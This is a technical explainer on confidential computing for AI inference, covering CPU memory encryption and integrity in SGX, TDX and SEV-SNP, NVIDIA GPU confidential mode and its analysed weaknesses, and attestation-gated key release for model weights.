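The engine also computed a 56-bit MAC for each line from its ciphertext, address and version. The chip had no room for all the version counters, so most were kept in ordinary memory, where an attacker could restore old values. Intel therefore arranged the counters in a tree. Eight version counters shared a line, whose MAC depended on a counter one level higher. Eight of those higher counters shared another line, and so on up to a 4-kilobyte root inside the processor.

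Every write advanced the counters along the path to the root. An attacker could restore the old data, the old codes and every old counter in memory, but not the root, so at least one code on the path would not match. After a mismatch, the engine discarded the data and locked the memory controller until someone restarted the machine, which gave it new keys. Gueron estimated that forging a single code by trial and error would take about two million years.

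The tree used a lot of memory and bandwidth. Programs could use only 96 of the protected region's 128 megabytes. A read could require six lines from memory instead of one, although a small cache of recent counters often reduced this to two. In Gueron's tests, the engine slowed a program that plays the board game Go by 2.2 to 14 per cent, with an average of 5.5 per cent. Gueron had chosen tests that avoided most of SGX's other overheads.

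### What Intel gave up for larger memory

A cloud server needs far more than 96 megabytes. At the same proportions, a server with one terabyte of memory would use about 256 gigabytes for counters and codes. Each extra level of the tree multiplies the memory it can protect by eight, so a tree with the same small root would need five more levels, and a read might have to check all of them.

Intel removed the tree from its server chips. *Supporting Intel® SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2025; first published by Intel in 2021) explains that this left only a small delay on each memory operation. The change also allowed SGX's encrypted memory to grow from 512 megabytes to one terabyte, according to *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues).

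When Intel dropped the tree, it also gave up integrity and freshness against anyone with physical access to the memory. Even confidentiality now holds only against someone who sees each ciphertext once. Intel kept all three protections on the link between two processors in the same server. A link probably needs much less bookkeeping, because it carries a stream of messages and doesn't require a stored version for every line in memory.

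The tree had also stopped some software attacks. Malicious software might use the server's complicated memory settings to make two addresses, one protected and one not, lead to the same memory cells, which is called aliasing. It could then change protected data through the unprotected address. The tree would have caught the change. As a substitute, Johnson and colleagues used one spare bit in the error-correction data of each line to mark the lines that SGX had written. If ordinary software reads a marked line, the processor returns a fixed value. If SGX reads an unmarked line, the processor treats this as an attack and disables SGX. The hardware cannot detect two *protected* addresses that lead to the same cells, so trusted firmware checks for these when the server starts.

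### Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP

TDX offers two levels of protection. In logical integrity mode, the processor keeps an ownership bit for every cache line. A write by a confidential virtual machine sets the bit to 1, and a write by the hypervisor or any other outside software clears it to 0. The hypervisor can still overwrite a confidential line, but when the virtual machine next reads it, the processor finds the bit cleared and returns an error with a fixed pattern in place of the data. A hypervisor that tries to read a confidential line also gets a fixed pattern instead of the ciphertext.

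Cryptographic integrity mode adds a 28-bit MAC to each line (Intel's paper also gives the length as 29 bits). The MAC covers the ciphertext, its location and the ownership bit, so it detects altered data and lines moved to another address or copied from another virtual machine. According to Intel, it also gives better protection against Rowhammer and similar attacks. The processor stores the MAC in memory chips meant for error correction. This requires no extra bandwidth but leaves less space for repairing ordinary faults, which makes the memory somewhat less reliable.

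The message authentication code (MAC) includes no version counter, so an old memory line with its old code still passes the check. Intel (2025) lists the MAC-based integrity mode for fifth-generation Xeon processors and for Xeon 6 processors with performance cores. Older servers have only logical integrity.

AMD relies on a record of who owns each page of memory. Its SEV-SNP technology is meant to ensure that a virtual machine reading a private page either sees the value it last wrote or gets an error (AMD, 2020). SEV-SNP does this with the Reverse Map Table, which has an entry for every 4-kilobyte page that virtual machines may use. Each entry names the page's owner and the address at which the page should appear to that owner. The processor checks the entry before any write, so a hypervisor cannot overwrite a tenant's page with junk or an older copy.

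The hypervisor might still try to redirect a tenant's address to a different page. To prevent this, the virtual machine must confirm each new page with an instruction that only it can use for its own memory. If the hypervisor later substitutes another page, the virtual machine gets an error because it has not confirmed that page.

AMD did not check the hypervisor's reads, in the mistaken belief that encryption already protected the data. Because AMD's encryption is deterministic too, a hypervisor could work out secrets from cryptographic programs by watching the ciphertext change. Researchers led by Yinqian Zhang presented this attack, called CipherLeaks, at a security conference in 2021.

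AMD later added Ciphertext Hiding to its Zen 5 processors. With this feature on, a hypervisor that tries to read a protected page gets only ones. Linux supports it from version 6.18, according to a kernel mailing-list message by Bonzini (2025). The operator has to enable it, so a tenant on a Zen 5 server does not necessarily have this protection.

| Protection | Client SGX | Server SGX (2021 design) | TDX, logical integrity | TDX, cryptographic integrity | AMD SEV-SNP |
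|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same value written twice at one address | New ciphertext | Same ciphertext | Same ciphertext | Same ciphertext | Same ciphertext |
| Hypervisor reading ciphertext | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked | Blocked only with Ciphertext Hiding |
| Software altering or replaying memory | Detected | Blocked or detected | Blocked or detected | Blocked or detected | Blocked |
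| Secrecy from someone at the memory modules | Yes | Only if they see each ciphertext once | Only if they see each ciphertext once | Only if they see each ciphertext once | Only if they see each ciphertext once |
| Physical alteration detected | Yes | No | No | Partly | No |
| Physical replay detected | Yes | No | No | No | No |

The table gives the makers' stated guarantees. The server designs offer similar protection against software attacks, except that AMD's has a gap in hiding ciphertext. None of them protects against someone with physical access to the memory as well as the technology Intel sold for laptops a decade ago.

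### Why encryption and access control need each other

Data inside the processor are in plaintext, so encryption cannot separate programs there and access control must do it. SGX uses the same memory key for every protected program on the machine, so only the processor's checks keep those programs apart. This is still compute-space separation, but the chip enforces it instead of the operator's hypervisor.

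The checks cover only requests that pass through the processor. Someone who removes a memory module or attaches a probe to it bypasses those checks, and could read the data if it were not encrypted.

AMD's history shows how little encryption achieves without access control. The first two versions of SEV encrypted memory but did not stop the hypervisor from replaying or remapping it. AMD assumed at the time that the hypervisor might have bugs but would not be hostile. The Reverse Map Table allowed AMD to drop that assumption, but attackers could then target the table. *RMPocalypse* (2025) reports that a single unauthorised write to it defeated all of SEV-SNP's guarantees on Zen 3, Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors, even though the encryption was intact.

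Access control can also fail because of hardware outside the chip. The processor checks an address before sending it to the memory module, but an interposer can change the address on the way, as researchers did in the Battering RAM attack. An encryption engine with a counter tree would detect that the wrong data had come back, but one that uses only AES-XTS could not.

### The claim that hardware detects replay

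Some descriptions of confidential computing claim more than this. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), which covers servers that combine TDX with NVIDIA GPUs, says in its background section that hardware detects tampering "by replay, corruption, or remapping", without distinguishing software attacks from physical ones.

The claim is fair for software attacks. If a hypervisor writes old ciphertext over a confidential line, the write clears the line's ownership bit, and the virtual machine gets an error at the next read. But Intel contradicts the claim for physical attacks. It said in a 2025 statement that AES-XTS memory encryption provides "no integrity or anti-replay protection against attackers with physical capabilities", and in its 2026 paper it answered "No" to physical replay protection in both TDX modes. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists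 only "software replay attacks" among the replays that TDX mitigates.

A benchmark on a TDX server measures the overhead of encryption without a counter tree. A low result therefore doesn't show that full replay protection, which is stronger, would also have low overhead.

Researchers are trying to restore freshness with overhead low enough for servers. *Secure Scattered Memory* (2024) proposes a design based on secret sharing, which splits data into pieces that reveal nothing on their own. In the paper's tests, the design protected against replay and was 10 per cent slower than AES-XTS. But it would need new hardware. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel has indicated that a microcode update cannot change the encryption engine in its existing processors. The servers now in data centres will therefore keep deterministic encryption until their owners replace them.

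## Extending the protected space to GPUs

A confidential virtual machine protects data in the CPU and its memory, but a language model does most of its computing on a GPU. By default, the CPU treats a GPU as untrusted, like a disk or a network card, and blocks it from the virtual machine's private memory. With NVIDIA's GPU confidential computing, the virtual machine encrypts data before sending them to the GPU, which decrypts them only after they arrive.

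### Why the GPU needs a confidential virtual machine

A GPU depends on software running on a CPU. The driver loads the GPU's firmware, allocates its memory and sends it work, and the prompt and the weights pass through CPU memory on their way in. If all this happened in an ordinary virtual machine, the hypervisor could read the data before it reached the GPU and could send commands to the GPU. Gu and colleagues therefore count the CVM as part of the GPU's trusted computing base. An attacker who breaks into the CVM also controls the GPU.

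*NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) states that in August 2025 NVIDIA required a server CPU with Intel TDX or AMD SEV, and recommended SEV-SNP on AMD. NVIDIA now also offers a bare-metal version, announced in October 2026, in which the model's owner operates and verifies a whole dedicated server.

The GPU itself also has to change. Graviton, an academic design from 2018, needed a modified command processor, which its designers could only emulate because outsiders cannot alter NVIDIA's chips.

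### Starting the GPU in confidential mode

An H100 contains several small processors besides the cores that do the arithmetic. NVIDIA has published little about them, so Gu and colleagues worked out their roles from patents, open-source drivers and the messages that pass between the driver and the GPU. Four kinds matter here:

- The Foundation Security Processor starts first and checks the firmware that comes after it.
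- The GPU System Processor manages the GPU and agrees on encryption keys with the driver.
- The Secure Processor, or SEC2, appears to set up the protected memory and produce the attestation report. It also checks signed commands.
- The copy engines move data in and out of the GPU, encrypting or decrypting them on the way.

The GPU begins with a secure boot, in which each component checks the digital signature on the next one's firmware before letting it run. The Foundation Security Processor starts from code fixed in the chip. It verifies the first part of the System Processor's firmware, and that part verifies the rest. The driver delivers this firmware through memory that the operator can alter, but altered firmware would fail the signature check.

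The driver and the System Processor then agree on a shared secret using a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which works even if someone is listening to every message. From this secret they derive 44 session keys. Six protect traffic with the System Processor, six protect traffic to SEC2, and the other 32 belong to the copy engines. Each of the H100's eight logical copy engines has separate keys for the two directions of travel and for two kinds of software, the driver and ordinary programs (8 × 2 × 2 = 32).

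SEC2 sets aside most of the GPU's memory as the *compute protected region*. Data there are in plaintext, so the cores can work on them directly. Once a computing engine has used the region, the hardware blocks that engine from all memory outside it, so a program on the GPU cannot write a secret where the host could read it. The copy engines can move data out, but they encrypt any data they write to unprotected memory.

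A firewall on the PCIe connection keeps the host out of the protected region and hides most of the GPU's control registers. The GPU also disables its hardware debugging port and its performance counters, because counts of a program's operations could reveal what the program is doing. A developer mode leaves the counters on, but a GPU in that mode fails attestation.

The driver does not accept work until a "ready" bit is set. NVIDIA's attestation software normally sets it after checking the GPU's report, but users can also set it by hand, so a GPU that accepts work has not necessarily passed the check. When the tenant leaves, SEC2 deletes the session keys and wipes the memory before the host can access it again.

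### One tensor's journey

Suppose the insurer's software splits a medical claim into 2,000 tokens (short pieces of text) and represents each as a four-byte number. The result is a tensor, or array of numbers, of 8,000 bytes. It travels to the GPU and back as follows:

1. The tensor starts in the CVM's encrypted private memory, and the CPU decrypts it on reading it.
2. NVIDIA's software in the CVM encrypts the tensor again, this time with a session key that it shares with a copy engine. It puts the ciphertext in a *bounce buffer*, a piece of ordinary memory that the hypervisor and the GPU can both read.
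3. The copy engine fetches the ciphertext over PCIe. A bus analyser on the link would record only the ciphertext.
4. The copy engine checks that nobody has changed the data, decrypts them and writes the plaintext to the protected region.
5. The GPU's cores compute on the tensor and leave the result in the protected region.
6. A copy engine encrypts the result with the key for the return direction and places it in a bounce buffer. It also sends an encrypted signal that the work is done.
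7. The software in the CVM copies the ciphertext into private memory, then checks and decrypts it.

Nertney and Mandakolathur outline this route. Gu and colleagues could not observe all of it, because the part of NVIDIA's software that handles users' data is closed source.

The encryption on this route is stronger than the AES-XTS that protects the CPU's memory. NVIDIA uses AES-GCM with 256-bit keys. For each 16-byte block, slightly simplified, the formula is:

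C = P ⊕ E(K, IV ‖ j)

Here K is the session key and j is the block's position in the message. The tensor has 500 blocks. IV is the initialisation vector, a 96-bit number that changes with every message, so sending the same claim twice gives two unrelated ciphertexts. AES-GCM also produces a message authentication code, called a tag, for each message.

The tag and the IV together stop replay attacks. The sender and receiver each count messages to keep track of the next IV. If an attacker resends an old message, the receiver tries to decrypt it with the next IV, the tag does not match, and the transfer fails. One counter at each end of a link therefore provides the replay protection that the original SGX got from its counter tree.

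AES-GCM fails badly if two messages use the same key and IV. XORing the two ciphertexts then cancels the keystream, leaving C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′, and an observer learns exactly where the messages differ. The two ends must therefore change keys before the IVs run out. Nertney and Mandakolathur wrote in August 2025 that NVIDIA's software supports this automatically. But in release notes from the same month, NVIDIA (2025) listed key replacement as unsupported on Blackwell GPUs and in the eight-GPU mode for Hopper. In the Hopper mode, an application crashes when it runs out of IVs, and the customer has to restart the CVM to get new keys. A crash is much safer than reusing an IV, but it would interrupt a medical service that relied on the application.

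NVIDIA also advertises that customers need "no code changes", which is true of many programs but not all. The 2025 release notes list dozens of functions that do not work in confidential mode. Some of them register a program's own memory for direct use by the GPU, which the CVM does not allow.

### What IBM Research and Ohio State found

Gu and colleagues, from IBM Research and Ohio State University, tested how well these protections work on an H100. They assigned one GPU to a CVM on an AMD server and modified NVIDIA's open-source drivers to record what passed between the two. To observe the closed-source parts, they replaced OpenSSL, the encryption library that NVIDIA's software uses, with their own version that logged each call.

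Gu and colleagues first tested the firewall by acting as a hostile host. Their program read the GPU's 16-megabyte register space in about 4.2 million reads of four bytes each. With confidential mode off, 7.94 per cent of the reads, or roughly 333,000, returned a non-zero value. With the mode on, 99.78 per cent returned zero and only 1,042 fields still returned a value. The researchers could not tell what most of these fields do, and asked NVIDIA why they need to stay visible.

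In their conference slides, Gu and colleagues describe this as hiding 99.78 per cent of control registers. That slightly overstates the result, since many of the addresses may never have held a register. The fall from about 333,000 readable values to 1,042 is a better measure. The scan also tested only reads, so it does not show which addresses a host could write to.

Next, they examined the six routes by which data and commands travel between the CVM and the GPU.

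| Data path | What it carries | What Gu and colleagues found | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commands to the System Processor | Requests to manage the GPU, and its replies | Encrypted contents, but readable headers, addresses and queue positions | Encrypt this metadata too |
| Transfers through the System Processor | Small blocks of GPU memory that the driver reads or writes | Encrypted contents, but timing that reveals larger transfers | Make every request take the same time, or add random delays |
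| Memory faults | Reports of invalid memory accesses | Encrypted reports, but a visible pointer that moves when a fault occurs (low risk) | None |
| Unified virtual memory | Commands that move data between CPU and GPU memory | Mostly encrypted, but with an exposed queue for setting up the channels | Encrypt the queue's fields |
| Memory scrubbing | Commands to erase freed memory | Signed but readable commands, and unprotected completion signals | Stronger protection for the whole channel |
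| CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform | Weights, prompts and the programs that process them | Unknown, because the software is closed source | Encrypt the data and programs, and protect the command queues |

The first path has the most serious weakness. A hostile host cannot read or forge the contents of a command, but it can see the queue where commands wait. The number of entries a command takes up can reveal its type. The host can also change the markers that show which command comes next. Gu and colleagues conclude that the host might make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, though they do not report carrying out such an attack.

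The timing result covers only small transfers on the path the driver uses for its own housekeeping. The researchers timed 4,394 transfers over the life of one CVM. Transfers of 8 to 256 bytes all took about the same time, while transfers of 4,096 bytes, a single page of memory, took noticeably longer, so an observer could tell the two groups apart. Weights and prompts probably travel through the copy engines, whose timing the researchers did not measure.

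Memory scrubbing has a weakness because SEC2's hardware can decrypt messages but cannot encrypt them, so it cannot protect the signals it sends back. An attacker on the host might fake the signal that SEC2 has finished erasing a block. Newer drivers have a separate encryption key for scrubbing but do not yet use it. Gu and colleagues suspect that NVIDIA plans to use it later.

None of the findings exposed a prompt or a model weight. But the researchers could say least about the CUDA path, which carries the data customers care about most. They saw NVIDIA's software fetch the right kinds of keys for this path but had to infer how it should use them, so customers who rely on the path are trusting NVIDIA's word.

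Gu and colleagues reported their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, and their paper does not mention a reply. They tested drivers from the 550 and 570 series. NVIDIA was using a 595-series driver by July 2026, so it may have fixed some of these problems since then.

### Encrypting the links between GPUs

The insurer's model has to be split across several GPUs, which exchange intermediate results over NVLink throughout the computation.

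On Hopper, NVIDIA offers a mode called Protected PCIe, which gives one CVM all eight GPUs in a server and the four switches that connect them. The software encrypts traffic between the CPU and the GPUs but not between GPUs. NVIDIA says it removed NVLink encryption from this mode to improve performance. No other tenant has a GPU on the server, so the main remaining risk is that someone taps the links or tampers with the switches.

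In confidential mode, Hopper customers have to choose between one GPU and eight. In the earlier example of four tenants on one server, the bank needed four H100s, so it would have to rent all eight, and the other three tenants would have to move. The clinic and the start-up would have more choice, because NVIDIA's August 2025 software allows several CVMs on one server, each with one Hopper GPU. NVIDIA's *Supported Platforms* describes a stricter design for confidential containers, in which all the GPUs on a host must belong to one virtual machine.

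Encrypting NVLink is harder than encrypting PCIe because NVLink is much faster. NVIDIA lists 1,800 gigabytes per second for each Blackwell GPU's NVLink connection and 256 for its PCIe connection, counting both directions. GPUs without special link hardware could still exchange data securely by the method they use with the CPU. The sending GPU would encrypt the data into a small unprotected part of its memory, and the receiving GPU would copy and decrypt it. This copying would slow the link down. Each pair of GPUs would also need its own keys, and a server with eight GPUs has 28 pairs.

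Blackwell GPUs have circuits that encrypt NVLink traffic. According to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, these circuits work at close to the link's full speed.

Software support arrived later than the hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur described encrypted groups of up to eight Blackwell GPUs in August 2025, but according to that month's release notes, each CVM could still use only one GPU. A user in the same forum thread later reported eight B200 GPUs working with NVLink encryption on the 590 driver. By July 2026, NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* listed the feature for the B200 and B300, and reported throughput 1 to 7.5 per cent lower with confidential mode on. Buyers should check the release notes for their exact driver, since a white paper may describe features that customers cannot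 use yet.

Larger models may run across several servers. A network card can normally read a GPU's memory directly through a feature called GPUDirect RDMA. The 2025 release notes list this as incompatible with confidential mode, so data for another server would have to go through the CVM first.

### Does Blackwell encrypt its own memory?

The GPU's cores need plaintext, but the GPU could still encrypt data on the way to its memory chips, as a server CPU does. Descriptions of Blackwell differ on whether it does this. *Secure AI*, a marketing page from the server maker Supermicro, says that code and data "remain encrypted during computation" on Blackwell systems.

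NVIDIA's documents do not show that its GPUs encrypt data in HBM. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe encryption on every path into and out of the GPU, but do not mention any for HBM. The 2025 release notes state that the RTX PRO 6000, a Blackwell card with separate memory chips, encrypts traffic between the GPU and those chips, but their entry for the B200, which uses HBM, does not mention such encryption.

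Data in a B200's HBM are probably stored in plaintext and protected by the packaging. The HBM sits beside the processor in a sealed package, so inserting an interposer between them is harder than inserting one under an ordinary memory module. Gu and colleagues exclude attacks that open the package, and note that such attacks would probably destroy the chip. Anyone worried about attacks by a well-equipped laboratory should assume that the HBM is unencrypted until NVIDIA confirms that it is encrypted.

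### Trusted device I/O

Bounce buffers have two drawbacks. The CPU spends time encrypting and copying data, and NVIDIA's programmers have to decide what to encrypt for each kind of message. Most of the leaks that Gu and colleagues found came from older parts of the software whose metadata nobody had protected.

Trusted device I/O removes the bounce buffer by letting the GPU read and write the CVM's private memory directly. Intel calls its version TDX Connect, and AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. Both combine three industry standards:

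- SPDM, which the GPU already uses to agree on session keys, also authenticates the GPU to the CPU.
- Integrity and Data Encryption (IDE) encrypts PCIe traffic in hardware, commands as well as data.
- The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP) controls when a device may join a CVM and when it must leave.

When the operator assigns a GPU to a CVM, trusted software or firmware on the CPU side checks the GPU's identity and firmware measurements and passes the evidence to the CVM, which makes the final decision. If the CVM accepts the GPU, the processor lets the GPU access the CVM's private memory, and the IOMMU blocks every other device. In Intel's version, a mark on each PCIe packet distinguishes trusted traffic from the rest.

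The tensor then takes a much shorter path. The GPU requests it from private memory, the CPU's memory controller decrypts it, and the PCIe hardware encrypts it before sending it to the GPU. Software no longer has to encrypt the tensor or place a copy in memory that the hypervisor can read. This should also hide much of the exposed metadata if NVIDIA moves its command queues into private memory, but it would not hide the timing of transfers.

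Trusted I/O requires the CVM to trust the GPU more. A GPU with faulty firmware can then reach the CVM's private memory as well as shared memory, whereas with bounce buffers it can reach only what the CVM has placed in shared memory.

Customers have waited a long time for this feature. The CPU, GPU, firmware and driver must all support it, and any PCIe switch between the CPU and the GPU must pass the encrypted traffic through. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe it in one place as an available alternative for Blackwell and in another as a future feature. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell both still used only bounce buffers as of the 590 driver. Linux added initial support for PCIe link encryption and device authentication in version 6.19, in February 2026, with more to follow.

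### From one GPU to a rack

NVIDIA's newest design, the Vera Rubin NVL72, extends the protected space to a whole rack of 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA says the platform's chips are in full production. VentureBeat calls it the first rack-scale platform with confidential computing across CPUs, GPUs and NVLink.

| | Hopper (H100, H200) | Blackwell (B200, B300) | Vera Rubin NVL72 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CPU that provides the protected space | Intel or AMD | Intel or AMD | NVIDIA Vera |
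| CPU-to-GPU traffic | Software encryption through bounce buffers | Bounce buffers as of the 590 driver; hardware designed for trusted I/O | Encrypted chip-to-chip link, with TDISP and IDE for PCIe devices |
| GPU-to-GPU traffic over NVLink | Not encrypted | Encrypted in hardware | Encrypted in hardware |
| GPUs in one protected space | One or eight | Up to eight | 72 |

The Vera Rubin column relies on NVIDIA's own description. Gu and colleagues tested only an H100, and a Vera Rubin rack has many more components that must all work correctly. Its NVLink is twice as fast as Blackwell's, at 3,600 gigabytes per second for each GPU, so the encryption hardware has to keep up with twice the traffic.

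The table leaves out racks that combine Blackwell GPUs with NVIDIA's older Grace CPU because the evidence on them conflicts. Supermicro markets one such rack, the GB300 NVL72, with NVIDIA Confidential Computing. A reply in another forum thread, *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*, says that the lack of support is specific to the GB10, a smaller chip. But NVIDIA's comparison of its two CPUs lists confidential computing as "NA" for Grace and "Supported" for Vera, and *Supported Platforms* does not list any Grace-based racks.

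Both sides could be partly right if the Blackwell GPUs in these racks have the confidential mode but the Grace CPU cannot provide a CVM to go with it. The weights would then be exposed in CPU memory before they reached a GPU. A customer considering such a rack should ask the supplier which technology protects the CPU and request an attestation report that covers both chips.

### Other makers' accelerators

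AI developers increasingly use chips from several makers. Anthropic, for example, trains and runs models on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium and NVIDIA GPUs. *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, an essay elsiejang1 wrote after November 2025, states that TPUs did not yet support confidential computing. A CVM on the host could still protect data in CPU memory, but not after the data reached the TPU.

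It is less clear whether AMD's Instinct GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips have protection comparable to NVIDIA's. VentureBeat contrasts Vera Rubin with AMD's Helios rack, which it says is built around open standards for connecting chips. Open standards make it easier to mix suppliers, but a rack can use them whether or not its GPUs can shut out the host. Buyers can ask whether a chip blocks the host from its memory, encrypts each link and signs an attestation report, and which CVMs it works with.

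These answers matter even to a developer that uses NVIDIA's confidential mode for most of its work. If the developer also puts the same weights on a chip without such protection, a thief only needs to attack that chip.

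## Checking the machine before releasing keys

Encrypted memory and a protected GPU do not help a customer who sends data to the wrong machine. An ordinary server, or one with its confidential mode switched off, can run the same model and return the same answers. So before the AI developer releases the key to its weights, it needs evidence of what hardware and software will receive the weights.

Ordinary cloud systems release keys on weaker evidence. In Kubernetes, a program presents an identity to a secrets broker, which returns the secrets that identity is allowed to have. Confidential AI's *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads* explains that the broker trusts the control plane, the software that manages the cluster. The operator of a rented cluster often runs that software and could give the same identity to its own program. Attestation replaces this identity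 with a report signed by the chip.

### From boot to loaded weights

Suppose the insurer's server is starting up. The encrypted weights are on the cloud company's disks, and the developer keeps the key in a key service it runs.

1. The server boots and the processor measures the software. A measurement is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes completely if one bit of the software changes. On AMD servers, a security processor inside the chip hashes the virtual machine's firmware, kernel, start-up files and kernel settings. Each layer then checks the next before running it. Without measurement, the operator could add a program that copies prompts, and the report would look the same.
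2. The developer's key service sends a nonce, a random number that it has never used before, and the server must include it in its report. Without a nonce, an attacker can reuse an old report.
3. The virtual machine collects signed reports from the CPU and the GPU. If the developer checked only the CPU, the weights might go to a GPU whose memory the host can read. If it checked only the GPU, the host might read them in CPU memory on the way.
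4. The key service follows the certificates from each chip to its maker and asks whether the maker has revoked any of them. If it skips the certificates, anyone can write a report and sign it with a homemade key. If it skips revocation, it may accept a key that the maker knows is stolen.
5. The key service compares the measurements with reference values. Without this comparison, a genuine chip running hostile software would pass.
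6. The key service checks that the report belongs to the connection it arrived on. Otherwise an attacker in the middle could pass on a report from a different machine.
7. The key service sends the key, encrypted so that only the attested machine can read it. If it sent the key unencrypted, the operator could copy it from the network.
8. The virtual machine decrypts the weights, checks that nobody has altered them and loads them. If it skips the check, the operator could substitute another model, or a model file that contains malicious code.

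The insurer's software goes through the same checks before it sends a medical claim.

Even large companies miss steps in this check. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes a review of Private Processing, the confidential service that Meta built for AI features in WhatsApp. Before the review, the server's report had no timestamp or random value from the user's phone. An attacker who broke into a protected machine once could have saved its report and connection keys, then impersonated it indefinitely. The phone now supplies that random value, called a nonce.

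The fifth step has to check firmware versions as well as software, because old firmware may have known flaws. To make the versions hard to fake, each AMD chip derives the key that signs its reports from its firmware version numbers and a secret fused into the chip. AMD's certificate for that key lists the versions. Trail of Bits reports that Meta's app reads the versions from the certificate, because compromised firmware cannot forge AMD's signature, and rejects any below a minimum set in the app's code.

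Approvals and certificates expire, so the virtual machine also needs the correct time. A hostile host could set the clock back to make an expired approval appear valid. According to the technical paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026), Meta's virtual machines get the time from an authenticated server at boot and then rely on a processor counter that the hypervisor cannot influence.

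All eight steps depend on the chip's report being genuine, but researchers have forged these reports. *Mior* (2026) describes how they did so on AMD servers, through a flaw in how trusted firmware sets up memory protection. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes forging reports on Intel servers by tampering with memory modules.

### Joining the GPU's report to the CPU's

NVIDIA burns a secret device identity key into each GPU during manufacture. When the GPU starts, it combines this key with measurements of its firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key, so different firmware produces a different attestation key. The device identity key signs a certificate for the attestation key, and the attestation key signs the GPU's attestation reports.

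Gu and colleagues traced how NVIDIA's verifier, a program inside the CVM, checks these signatures. It starts with two certificates from the GPU, one for its attestation key and one for its device key, and three from the driver, the last of which is NVIDIA's root certificate. The verifier replaces the driver's copy of the root with its own, because a compromised driver could supply a false root with a matching false chain. It then queries an NVIDIA online service to check whether any certificate has been revoked.

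The GPU's report contains 64 measurement records. Each consists of a format field, a size and the hash of one component, such as firmware or a configuration setting. Customers could not interpret these hashes on their own, so NVIDIA publishes *reference integrity manifests*, signed files that list the permitted values for each driver and firmware version. The verifier reads the version numbers in the report, downloads the matching manifests and checks NVIDIA's signature on them through a separate certificate chain. If any record differs from the permitted values, the GPU fails the check.

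The GPU's report still leaves out the software in the CVM that will handle the prompts, and the CPU's report does not cover the GPU. If the developer receives two valid reports separately, it cannot tell whether they come from the same server. An attacker might pair a report from a CVM with one from a GPU in another server, as Chuang and colleagues did in TEE.fail.

The usual solution is to let the CVM check the GPU. The CPU measures the verifier's code along with the CVM's other software, so a developer who recognises the measurement also knows which GPU checks the CVM makes and what happens if one fails. In Meta's design, the CVM shuts down if a check fails. Without such a rule, an image could mark an unchecked GPU as ready and use it. Meta's verifier is stricter than NVIDIA's manifests in that it accepts only the firmware versions Meta uses in its own data centres.

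A developer who wants to see the GPU's report directly can require the CVM to put a hash of it into the CPU's report, which has a field for data that the CVM chooses. The CPU's signature then covers both reports. This shows that the approved software in the CVM received that GPU report, but the developer still has to trust the software to have requested it from the right GPU.

### Who holds the keys

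In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the protected machine runs a general-purpose loader. The loader contains no secrets, because anyone with a copy could extract them and because the other parties need to inspect it. It receives the keys only after attestation.

The developer encrypts the weights in two layers, a method called envelope encryption:

- C = E(D, weights)
- W = E(M, D)

The weights are encrypted with a data key, which is itself encrypted with a master key that never leaves the key service. The cloud company stores the encrypted weights and the encrypted data key, but neither is useful without the master key. When the loader starts, it creates a new key pair in protected memory and has the public key included in the signed attestation report. It sends the report and the encrypted data key to the key service. The service checks the report, decrypts the data key with the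 master key, and returns it encrypted with the loader's public key. The operator's network carries the reply, but only the loader has the private key to decrypt it.

The insurer can protect its prompts similarly. Its software checks the loader's report and then encrypts each prompt so that only the loader can decrypt it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic also describe a weaker arrangement, in which the encryption ends at the operator's gateway. That arrangement protects the weights but not the medical claims. An insurer should therefore ask any supplier of "confidential inference" where the encrypted connection ends.

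| Data | Who controls the key | What decrypts the data |
|---|---|---|
| Weights in storage | The developer, through its key service | The loader in the protected machine |
| Prompt, encrypted end to end | The insurer's software and the loader | The loader |
| Prompt, with encryption ending at the gateway | The insurer's software and the operator | The operator's gateway |
| Answer, encrypted end to end | The insurer's software and the loader | The insurer's software |
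| Weights and prompts on their way to an NVIDIA GPU | The CVM and the GPU | The GPU's copy engine |

NVIDIA's GPUs depend on a CVM that handles the plaintext first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic outline an alternative in which only the accelerator can obtain the keys. The CPU would pass on ciphertext it could not decrypt, and would not need a TEE. This would shrink the trusted computing base considerably, but the accelerator would have to request keys and process encrypted requests by itself.

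The developer can run the key service on its own machines, which avoids the risks of the cloud company's key service. But the developer must then write code that validates attestation reports correctly, and a mistake could give the key to an attacker. The key service can instead run inside the protected machine, so that the master key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic conclude that the two highest security levels in RAND's scheme for protecting weights effectively require this. It is awkward because the machine loses its encrypted memory when it restarts, and some TEEs have no safe place to store a key during a restart.

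For especially dangerous models, the developer can keep the key service disconnected except when a server needs to load weights. A thief who takes over a server at any other time could not request a key. Wherever the service runs, it should log every decryption.

The developer also has to withdraw approval from old software. Suppose someone finds a flaw in version 3 of the loader and the developer releases version 4. If the key service still accepts version 3, an attacker can start that version on a genuine machine, pass attestation, receive the key and use the flaw to steal the weights. The key service must also reject any report from a machine with debug mode on, because debug mode lets the host inspect the protected machine.

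Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief may copy encrypted weights and wait for someone to break the encryption. They also warn that a break in the signature algorithms would let attackers forge attestation reports.

### What a matching measurement means

A matching hash proves which program is running, but not that the program is safe. If the developer approves a loader that writes every prompt to an unencrypted log, the loader will still pass attestation. The insurer therefore also needs a way to find out what the program does.

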